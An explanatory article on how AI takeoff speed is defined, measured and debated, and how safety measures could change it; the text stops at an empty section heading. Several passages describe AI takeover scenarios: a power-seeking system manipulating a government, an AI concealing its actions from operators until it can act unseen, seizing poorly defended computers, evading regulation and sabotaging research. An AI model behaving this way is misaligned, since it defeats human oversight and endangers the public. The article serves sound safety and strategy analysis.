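# Slow and fast AI takeoff, and how safety measures and development methods affect its speed

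## What takeoff speed means and how it is measured

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Some researchers expect it to take decades, others a few years, and others days or even hours. The length matters because people can correct a mistake only while they have time to notice it and the power to act on it. Sarma (2017) pointed out in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that in a gradual takeoff, people may have a chance to step in if the first systems have design flaws. Developers may be able to change the length of takeoff through the safety work they complete in advance and the way they build and use their systems.

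Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that can do nearly all of that work far better than the best people. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend.

Forecasts depend heavily on the exact wording of such definitions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which the RAND team interprets as also requiring employers to adopt the machines. The team concludes that definitions explain some, but by no means all, of the disagreement about AGI.

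### Good's feedback loop

The idea that takeoff might be fast rests largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better still. The British mathematician Irving John Good described this loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). He added that the first such machine would be the last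 invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that is an early statement of the alignment problem.

Good did not estimate how fast machines would improve. His argument holds whether a machine needs an afternoon to design its successor or ten years and a new chip factory. He also started from a machine that already beats people at everything. AI can speed up AI research well before that, by writing code or running experiments, so the feedback loop may begin while people still do much of the work. Much of the later disagreement about measurement is over what starting point to use and what to measure from then on.

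### Four definitions

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research group, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Other writers use the terms "hard" and "soft" takeoff, with slightly different boundaries. For example, Sarma calls a takeoff of many months or years soft, while Bostrom would call it moderate.

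Sarma also stresses that takeoff speed means the rate at which the AI's intelligence changes, which is separate from visible upheaval in the world. Sarma argues that a well-aligned superintelligence might even cause less disruption if it arrived quickly, because it would act with more insight. This depends entirely on the developers getting alignment right beforehand.

In 2018, alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with a recent rate near 3 percent, so even a slow takeoff would mean economic growth without modern precedent. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because weaker AI should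 already be very useful before more powerful AI arrives.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. Takeoff is fast if each doubling takes at most a quarter as long as the last, and slow if it takes at least half as long. Every doubling of world output since 1913 took at least half as long as the one before. AI Impacts found that output probably grew abruptly enough to fail Christiano's four-to-one test only between about 10,000 and 3,000 BC.

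Davidson prefers to measure takeoff speed by what AI is able to do. His measure is the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the brain does, including a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace the workers.

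Takeoff is measured by what AI could replace, even if nobody carries out the replacement. The summary published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, sets the starting point at AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. It describes the choice of 20 percent as fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving might account for 5 percent, while at 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy.

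Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague for measuring takeoff speed. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) looks instead at progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics, spacecraft and industrial chemistry. The baseline is the average pace at which human scientists and engineers have advanced these fields over the past 20 years or so. Takeoff speed is the number of years of progress at that pace that the fields make in each calendar year once AI can do all of their intellectual work. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months with little visible effect, and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate factories and chip production before the feedback loop accelerates, and the world becomes unrecognizable over years. Cotra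 suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will only speed up research somewhat or keep it from stalling.

Davidson sorts these measures into two kinds. Capabilities takeoff is the improvement of the AI systems themselves, and Bostrom and Davidson measure how long it takes. Impact takeoff is the change those systems cause in the world, which Christiano and Cotra track. A fast rise in capability makes a fast impact more likely, but regulation, safety concerns or scarce equipment can delay the impact for decades. Impact can also rise faster than capability if more advanced AI spreads through the economy with shorter delays than earlier AI did.

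### One future, four answers

Suppose, for illustration, that AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030 and all of them at the start of 2040, when AGI arrives. Superintelligence follows in the middle of 2041. Licensing rules, cautious managers and a shortage of robots keep AI out of most workplaces, so world output grows by only 4 percent a year through 2040. It then grows by 10 percent in 2041 and 30 percent in 2042, and doubles in 2043. Meanwhile, the physical technologies advance as much in 2040 as they would have in two years at the old pace, followed by five years' worth of progress in 2041, 20 in 2042 and 60 in 2043.

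| Definition | What it counts | Result in this future | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | 18 months | Moderate |
| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of output precedes the first one-year doubling | Output grows only 55 percent in the four years before 2043 | Fast |
| Davidson | Time from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks | Ten years | Gradual (Davidson sets no labels) |
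| Cotra | Years of physical-technology progress per calendar year | 87 years of progress in four | Slow |

The 55 percent is the total growth over 2039 to 2042 (1.04 × 1.04 × 1.10 × 1.30 ≈ 1.55), well short of a doubling.

If governments relaxed the licensing rules earlier, and output grew 19 percent a year from 2039 to 2042 before doubling in 2043, Christiano's output test would classify takeoff as slow instead of fast, even though every AI system would still arrive on the same day with the same abilities. By this test, a rule that keeps AI out of the economy can make takeoff faster. Anyone who proposes a safety measure to slow takeoff therefore has to specify which of these quantities it would slow.

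The flip doesn't depend on an odd choice of numbers either. The blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI growing steadily from a tiny base barely shows in world output until shortly before it dominates. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Over the preceding four years, AI output rose from about 1 percent to 100 percent of human output. Together with some growth in human output, this doubled the total, so takeoff is slow, but only just. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is only half of human output. The total grew by little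 more than half in the four years before that, so takeoff is fast.

A modest difference in growth rates therefore determines whether a takeoff is called slow or fast. Christiano assigned almost all of the probability of a fast takeoff to futures close to the boundary between the two.

### Losing control before growth speeds up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster now at the AI Futures Project research group, has a deeper objection to using output to measure takeoff. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, is what matters for safety. Advancing AI would cause both faster growth and the loss of control, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. To speed up the whole world economy, companies must design products, build factories and displace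 established competitors. An AI system seeking power might need only to persuade a government that the system's critics are paranoid. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be too expensive to replace office workers but still be a formidable political adviser.

One of Kokotajlo's scenarios shows how badly the output test can mislead. A government and a technology company build a human-level AGI so large that an hour of its thinking costs $10,000. It is clever enough to neutralize its opponents, and people soon pass the point of no return. But the economy speeds up only gradually, because the system is expensive and computing power is scarce. Output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test.

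Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world economic growth did not accelerate strongly until around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the analogy. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. He argued that AI products should have much shorter development cycles than earlier inventions, so companies could use each generation in the months or years before a much better one appeared.

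That reply makes it more plausible that growth would come first, but it does not show that the two dates must be close together. Kokotajlo's case against the measure requires only that they can be far apart, which seems right. Davidson, who reports economic measures, also accepts that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist.

Under Kokotajlo's replacement definition, a takeoff is slower to the extent that, in the run-up to the point of no return, smaller failures have served as warnings, the leading AI systems are diverse, people are alarmed, many projects are at the frontier, and new technology has already made the world strange. This definition is harder to use since, as Kokotajlo admits, it has no precise criteria, but he prefers it because it describes what people care about.

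### Speed, continuity and timelines

Takeoff speed is different from continuity, which is whether capability rises without large jumps. A takeoff can be both continuous and fast. In Davidson's model, AI improves continuously with research effort, but the step from 20 to 100 percent of tasks can still take less than a year. A takeoff can also be slow and discontinuous, for example if a laboratory finds a method that produces a sudden jump and then spends a decade on the next advance.

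Timelines describe how long AI will take to reach a milestone such as AGI, whereas takeoff speed describes how quickly AI advances afterwards (or, on Davidson's measure, just before). Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk now expect AGI very soon, followed by a very slow takeoff. This is partly because people who expect AGI within a year or two often use the term for a less capable system, which lengthens the takeoff they predict.

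Takeoff speed and the arrival date of AGI affect each other. Davidson observes that if the difficulty of building AGI stays fixed, a faster takeoff means a later AGI, because the weaker systems that come first do less to speed up research. Under Christiano's test, a slow takeoff is hard to reconcile with very short timelines. For output to double in 2030 after a slow takeoff, it would also have to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029.

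### Milestones inside AI research

The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term AGI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses narrower milestones, most of them about automating AI research, and measures takeoff from the first milestone to superintelligence.

- **Automated Coder (AC).** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as AI for which the leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company might still gain by keeping the engineers.
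- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place this roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** This is AI better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The 2025 model gives a concrete test: with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the system could fully automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in today's United States.

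AC and SAR differ mainly in research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. A company with an AC can write the code for an experiment very quickly but may still wait for a person to decide which experiment is worth the computing time. Because this measure starts at AC, before AI matches people in general ability, it will usually show a longer takeoff than Bostrom's for the same events.

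### Three moments at which a safety measure can act

A safety measure can take effect before a developer trains a model, uses it internally, or releases it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, criticized company policies for concentrating on release. It compares pre-release tests to crash tests for cars, which suit a product whose main danger is to its users. But even before release, employees can misuse a powerful model, thieves can steal it, and the model itself might sabotage research while working inside the company. METR considers training the least reversible step. A company can end the risks of public access by withdrawing a model, but once the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) exist, somebody can steal them.

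Most legal obligations on AI developers begin at external release, and developers have few duties to disclose what they build and use internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where companies must give the US regulator detailed trial protocols before and during testing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that economic and strategic incentives could rapidly increase the number of systems that developers keep entirely for their own use.

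The internal stage is critical to takeoff speed because a company can use its AI for AI research without selling it to anyone. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has recently introduced delays both at this stage and before training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to text quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that this wait could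 grow over time. Delaying pretraining pushes back the next generation of AI, while the waiting period adds time to each turn of Good's loop.

Rules that apply when a model is released are more familiar. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for legislation and lists risk assessments for commercially released models first. Such assessments can keep a dangerous product from the public, but if they apply only at release, the company can keep using the same model to build its successor.

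## Arguments and historical evidence for gradual and sudden takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the best-known case for sudden takeoff. He argued for it in 2008 against the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they had shared, and the posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for AI that improves itself extremely fast. Christiano later argued for gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), which proposed the output test. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage and then debated Christiano in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

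Yudkowsky's opponents, Hanson and Christiano, also expect upheaval. Hanson has predicted that the world economy will eventually take between a month and a year to double. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to the writer Scott Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The dispute is mainly about how much the world will have changed because of weaker AI before the most powerful systems exist.

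### A threshold for self-improvement

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, started from compound interest. Someone who spends the income from a bond collects the same amount every year. Someone who reinvests it gets exponential growth, because each gain produces further gains:

dy/dt = m × y, so y = e^(m × t)

Here y is the amount invested (starting from 1), t is time and m is the rate of return. Human researchers improve their tools and knowledge, but not their brains. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms reinvests its gains in the system that does the research. Yudkowsky expected this loop either to stop quickly, as improvements fail to produce more improvements, or to accelerate out of control. He thought a gradual takeoff was unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength.

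Readers raised two good objections in the comments. One pointed out that m can take any value, so the equation sets no threshold between slow and fast. Capability doubles every year if m is 0.7 per year, and about every five weeks if m is 7. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff when the post said that nobody could predict the trajectory mathematically. Yudkowsky replied that the speeds people would experience as gradual are a small part of the possible range, much as few places in the universe have temperatures people can live in. The reader answered that AI starts out tied to the human timescale because people do all the early work of improving it.

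Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the first nuclear reactor as an example of a process with a threshold. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 from uranium and graphite bricks. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. The neutron level settles when k is below one but keeps climbing by itself when k is above one. The team raised k by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time. After each pull the neutron level rose and then leveled off, until the last pull took k to 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

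The paper describes three AI counterparts. In the first, each improvement takes exponentially more effort than the last, so self-improvement dies out. In the second, k is slightly above one, as it arguably already is for a world economy that reinvests its output, and AI speeds up growth gradually as it takes over more of the work. In the third, k is well above one and the returns come quickly. The AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky favored the third, partly because human ancestors became much more intelligent without each step taking evolution ten times as long as the one before.

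In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson accepted that the ability to redesign one's own mind would be new. But over the last few million years, dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone, and the overall growth rate has made a large, lasting jump only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Hanson thought one more factor was unlikely to cause another such jump unless economists' research on growth gave a reason to think this one was special.

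Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that a feedback loop behaves very differently with a multiplication factor of 0.999 than with one of 1.001, and that the mediocre AI might come only a month or even an hour earlier.

The reactor example supports Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to. About 0.6 percent of the reactor's neutrons came out late, from the further breakdown of fission products, and the reaction needed them to sustain itself. Yudkowsky notes that without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes, even with the same k. k determines whether growth sustains itself, but its speed also depends heavily on the length of each cycle. For AI, a cycle includes experiments, training runs and sometimes new chips. A developer whose cycle takes months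 could cross the threshold and still see gradual growth for a while. An important difference, which Yudkowsky points out himself, is that an AI, unlike uranium, may look for ways around whatever slows it down.

### Overtaking human researchers

Christiano argued that AI will overtake human researchers when both are improving AI at about the same speed. If human researchers take about a year to double what AI can do, AI's contribution should pass theirs when it can also produce a doubling in about a year. He asked why this would happen only once AI could produce a doubling in ten seconds. He suggested that later doublings might take six months, then three, and so on. If that pattern continued, all the doublings would take two years (12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months), so even a gradual takeoff would leave little time.

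Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough for this comparison to mean much. He also asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, limited the speed of the whole field. Christiano answered that he meant the field's actual output, with all such bottlenecks in place. If the bottlenecks kept AI from ever doubling that output, Christiano would have been wrong.

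A sudden increase in resources could interrupt a gradual takeoff. In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it had planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents them. If 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, the changes would take five years, and every later improvement would also run on all of the new hardware. Researchers call this kind of unused capacity an overhang. Yudkowsky saw another overhang in the speed of computer chips, which perform billions of steps per second, while neurons fire about a hundred times per second. A discovery that let existing chips think well could therefore cause a large jump in capability.

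The size of that jump depends on how much spare hardware is available at the time of the discovery. Yudkowsky imagined a modest project that could grow ten-thousandfold, but a model that already uses a large share of the world's best chips could not grow that much.

### A slightly worse version comes first

The main argument in *Takeoff speeds* is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier, and the slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much. Christiano also put the argument in financial terms. If it is worth spending a given amount to build an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, and collecting the profits in the meantime.

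Yudkowsky accepted the first step, in some sense, but rejected the second. He argued that an earlier system can contain 95 percent of a later system's technology without having 95 percent of its ability, or even 10 percent of its effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly at a fifth of the speed of their first successful plane. AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, added little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in how well programs played Go.

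Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump AlphaGo made. Go programs had improved slowly when individuals wrote them, and progress sped up when a large laboratory took over, but even then the jump equaled only a few years of progress. He expected such jumps to become rarer as investment grows, since a new project would have to beat an industry that had already tried the easy improvements. His claim was about what earlier systems could do, regardless of how much of the technology they contained. He argued that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would already have started the takeoff.

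This is a better argument than the one about shared technology because it doesn't depend on how many ideas the two systems share. But it assumes that people would run the earlier system in a way that started the process. They might not, for example if they considered it too dangerous.

Yudkowsky also expected sudden effects for a reason that holds even if AI ability rises smoothly. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Regulation can also limit an AI's effects until it is able to get around the rules. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes years, but one that could get around the approval process would change a great deal. Alexander's summary gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, where the rise from 5 to 15 results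 in a minor paper and the rise from 66 to 200 changes everything in society.

Christiano did not think regulation would hold AI back everywhere. He doubted that every country would refuse to build the factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment that AI could improve. The argument from concealment is harder to answer because, if it is right, the warning signs will be absent. It applies only if an AI has hidden goals and is good at judging whether it will get caught, which depends on how well developers have done at alignment and monitoring.

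### Chimpanzees and humans

Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains and, by Yudkowsky's figure, share about 95 percent of their DNA, yet only humans build reactors and spacecraft. Yudkowsky inferred that general intelligence might work like a machine that becomes far more powerful once it has its last gear, though in 2008 he called this only a light suggestion. The difference could instead come from many separate changes that added up over the millions of years since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated. The final change might also have affected motivation, for example by increasing curiosity, in which case AI might show no similar jump.

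Yudkowsky also read the growth of human ancestors' brains as evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because its wiring had improved. On this reading, better software makes extra hardware more valuable, which would tend to strengthen a feedback loop in AI.

According to Christiano, the comparison leaves out what evolution was selecting for. Chimpanzees did not survive by doing science, inventing technology or passing on a growing culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for a long time. AI developers want useful systems and will look for such changes from the start. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from nearly zero to millions overnight, but a company that cared about profit would have had a sales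 department all along.

Yudkowsky agreed that selecting directly for generality should change the curve, but he thought the human case was still evidence about which designs are possible. He reasoned that evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up a huge range of new abilities. For a gradual takeoff, AI would have to become useful enough to double the world economy over four years before anyone came across a similar change.

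The remaining, narrower disagreement is over whether AI companies would overlook a simple and very powerful improvement for years. They have strong reasons to look for one, but they can only select for what they know how to measure, and they may not know which change to try. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, ended with only a small shift toward expecting a very fast takeoff. Alexander came to think that we shouldn't rely much on the comparison. The human case shows that such a jump can happen, but it provides very little evidence about whether people searching for one would find it early or late.

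### One project or many

A sudden takeoff is most dangerous if it happens inside a single project that nobody else can match. Hanson questioned how plausible this scenario is by imagining a company called UberTool. The company plans to invent tools that help it invent better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge once it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

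The closest real example Hanson knew of a project to build rapidly improving tools was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a set of such tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ideas.

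Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was much weaker than an AI's would be. He put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped people write and communicate but did not make their users more intelligent.

He also doubted that a large community is always better than one mind. His outline of the 2013 paper, *New report*, mentions the chess match that Garry Kasparov won against "The World". Thousands of people have to share ideas slowly, through language, while a single large AI could directly connect everything it has read. This weakens the comparison with Engelbart, but it doesn't show that one AI project would outrun the others, since its competitors would have AI too.

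Hanson listed other conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead. The lead grows if a few crucial design choices matter more than many small ones, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks if competitors can copy each other or need each other's products. He thought information had leaked much more easily during the spread of farming and industry than when early life forms displaced their rivals, and this made him optimistic about AI. In an interview analyzed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun similarly argued that AI breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

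By 2021 Yudkowsky was disputing a different assumption, that the path to AGI will contain no important secrets. Christiano's view requires many companies to know which approach will work and to invest in it early. Yudkowsky argued that inventors, such as the Wright brothers, have often succeeded with methods slightly different from those getting most of the money, and that the field may spend a trillion dollars on AI without spending much on the method that turns out to matter. Christiano accepted that individual projects sometimes make sudden gains, but he expected this to be much rarer among the leading systems, whose developers have already used the easy improvements.

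### What the historical record shows

The economic evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). The researchers generalized Christiano's test by asking whether the world economy has ever doubled in n years without first completing a doubling in 4n years or less. They checked each date in Wikipedia's estimates of world output, most of which come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong.

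| Period | Time to double | Earlier doubling within four times as long? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 4,000 BC | 6,000 years | Probably not | Probable exception |
| 4,000 to 3,000 BC | 1,000 years | No | Exception |
| AD 1300 to 1600 | 300 years | Yes, though not in the 1,200 years just before | Not an exception |

The earliest case is uncertain because the data are sparse. Toward the end of the preceding period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. At that rate, the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, far more than the 24,000 that the test allows. The researchers thought the growth after 1300 might be a different kind of event because it partly made up for an earlier decline.

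By this test the industrial revolution was gradual, but the change that accompanied early farming probably was not. The data cover only these two of Hanson's three great transitions, so they hardly show that large transitions are always gradual. They are also of little use for judging a takeoff lasting months, since both exceptions took at least a thousand years.

AI Impacts also looked for jumps in particular technologies, and measured each one by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. The researchers found ten clear jumps of more than a century, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures. They also found 53 that were smaller or less certain. Large jumps therefore do happen, but rarely. Because the researchers looked for likely examples, these numbers don't measure the odds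 that a randomly chosen technology will jump.

The results also depend on what one measures. The first transatlantic telegraph cable cut message times from days to minutes or hours, but it didn't cause a jump in the whole economy. A jump in one AI ability could likewise have limited effects if other abilities, or the supply of chips, still held research back.

None of these technologies did research, so although a ship or a telegraph cable could help people design its successor, it couldn't design one itself. Yudkowsky made this point using Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If researchers who thought a million times faster than people took over chip design, he saw no reason why each generation should still take them a year and a half. It would take less than a minute if thinking were the only limit, although Alexander notes that other inputs would slow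 them down long before they reached that speed.

History still offers some evidence about those other inputs. Factories take time to build, experiments take time to run, and most inventions need many small improvements before they are useful, whoever makes them. But no earlier case shows how much faster research goes when the researchers themselves improve. Hanson would estimate this from economic research on growth. Yudkowsky prefers to reason about how thinking works, and complains that people who argue from precedents can always choose the ones that suit them. This may be why so few facts settle the dispute. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues studied, people on opposite sides of the debate about AI risk disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about current facts.

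### Large language models since 2020

Christiano's best-supported prediction is that AI would become useful gradually. In 2021 he expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". OpenAI had just released its programming model Codex, which he considered almost useless. Coding models have since improved through many releases and can now do tasks that take a skilled programmer a day or more.

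Revenue from AI coding tools grew much faster than Christiano had guessed. He suggested that Codex's value might quickly reach under $10 million a year and then double annually, which implies less than about $160 million by 2025. In late 2025, Anthropic and the maker of the code editor Cursor each announced annualized revenue of more than $1 billion from coding tools. Progress was fast, but it was gradual in the sense that each product had a useful predecessor.

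Yudkowsky had said that he wouldn't be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a huge leap in two. These results count somewhat against his theory because, as Christiano pointed out, someone who thinks almost anything could happen should be a little surprised each time the most ordinary outcome occurs. They don't refute the theory, which was mainly about what happens after AI passes a critical level.

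Investment has also grown much as Christiano expected. In 2021 he estimated AI research spending at about $10 billion a year and expected it to reach the trillions before the most dramatic changes. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. A few large technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centers for AI. The idea that a cheap project in a basement might overtake everyone, which Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky, looks much less plausible than it did in 2008.

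The evidence on secrets is mixed. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and every leading company could use it. Several companies now have models of similar ability. But a company can evidently keep a large lead even when its rivals have strong incentives to catch up. Christiano predicted in 2021 that the chip designer Nvidia would not keep its high markup and would do worse than other companies exposed to AI. He offered to bet on the chip manufacturer TSMC instead. Over the next four years, Nvidia's shares rose several times as much as TSMC's.

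Yudkowsky was more right about generality. He had argued against Hanson that AI could gain many abilities at once, without separate work on each, and he saw GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an early sign of this. Today one model can write software, translate and answer scientific questions. But he also doubted that AI would become broad enough to matter economically before it had the deeper generality that humans have. Either he was wrong about that, or today's models already have some of that deeper generality.

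Yudkowsky's suggestion that mediocre self-improvement might come only a month before great self-improvement has already proved wrong, at least if helping with AI research counts. AI has written code and run experiments for its own developers for much longer than that. His central premise, that improvement sustains itself at great speed beyond some threshold, remains untested because nobody has yet seen an AI do all of the research without people. Christiano's prediction about output is also untested. He thought it very likely that world economic growth would reach 10 percent in some year before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky expected growth to stay on trend until then. Growth is still near its usual rate, as both expected at this stage.

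Christiano did think a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to what it can do, and then one day changed their minds. So far companies have mostly used their models for research as soon as they were useful, which has kept this kind of overhang small. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is too short to change that, but a ban lasting years could create those conditions if developers kept improving their models in the meantime.

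## How alignment work done in advance could slow or speed takeoff

In a 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Oxford, treated takeoff speed as something people can change, whereas most arguments about takeoff treat its speed as something to predict. They concluded that strategists should push toward a slow takeoff and, in apparent conflict with this, that technical safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one.

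### Pushing for one future while preparing for another

Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred a slow takeoff mainly because it would leave time for much more safety work. Researchers don't know what form AGI will take, so some of their current work may prove useless. During a slow takeoff they could study the systems that pose the danger, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, and the total amount of safety work might grow hundreds of times. Competitors would have time to catch up, so a single faulty AI would be less likely to decide the outcome. However, Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether a world with many powerful AIs would be better overall.

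They would use today's research to prepare for a fast takeoff because of the same expected growth. If a slow takeoff will bring hundreds of times as much safety work later, a paper written now adds little to the total. In a fast takeoff, that paper could be a noticeable share of all the work ever done on the problem.

A simple formula shows why the two conclusions are consistent:

chance of a good outcome = p × F + (1 − p) × S

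Here p is the probability of a fast takeoff, F is the chance of a good outcome if takeoff is fast, and S is the chance if it is slow. Suppose p is 40 percent, F is 30 percent and S is 70 percent. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 54 percent. A policy that cuts p to 30 percent raises the overall chance to 58 percent, and the size of this gain depends on how much higher S is than F. Now suppose a research project would raise F by five percentage points but S by only half a point, because many other people would work on the problem in a slow takeoff. The project would add two points to the overall chance through F and only 0.3 through S. The choice of research therefore depends on which of F and S is easier to raise.

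One reader of the essay asked whether this assumes too much about how hard alignment is, because if a fast takeoff is almost hopeless, a little extra work on it may achieve nothing. The reply was that the objection should change the conclusion only modestly, since nobody has a robust estimate of the difficulty. That seems right, but it means the advice depends on the difficulty being uncertain and would be weaker if researchers learned that alignment would take decades to solve.

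A bigger complication is that research can also change p. If the project that raises F by five points also raises p from 40 to 45 percent, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 54.5 percent, and most of the gain is lost. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned that their own field could encourage people to build systems that recursively self-improve by drawing attention to how powerful the process is. They also noted that AI that imitates the brain might be harder to control but slower to improve itself. Alignment work can affect p in at least five ways, of which some raise it and others lower it.

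### Removing an AI's own reason to improve itself

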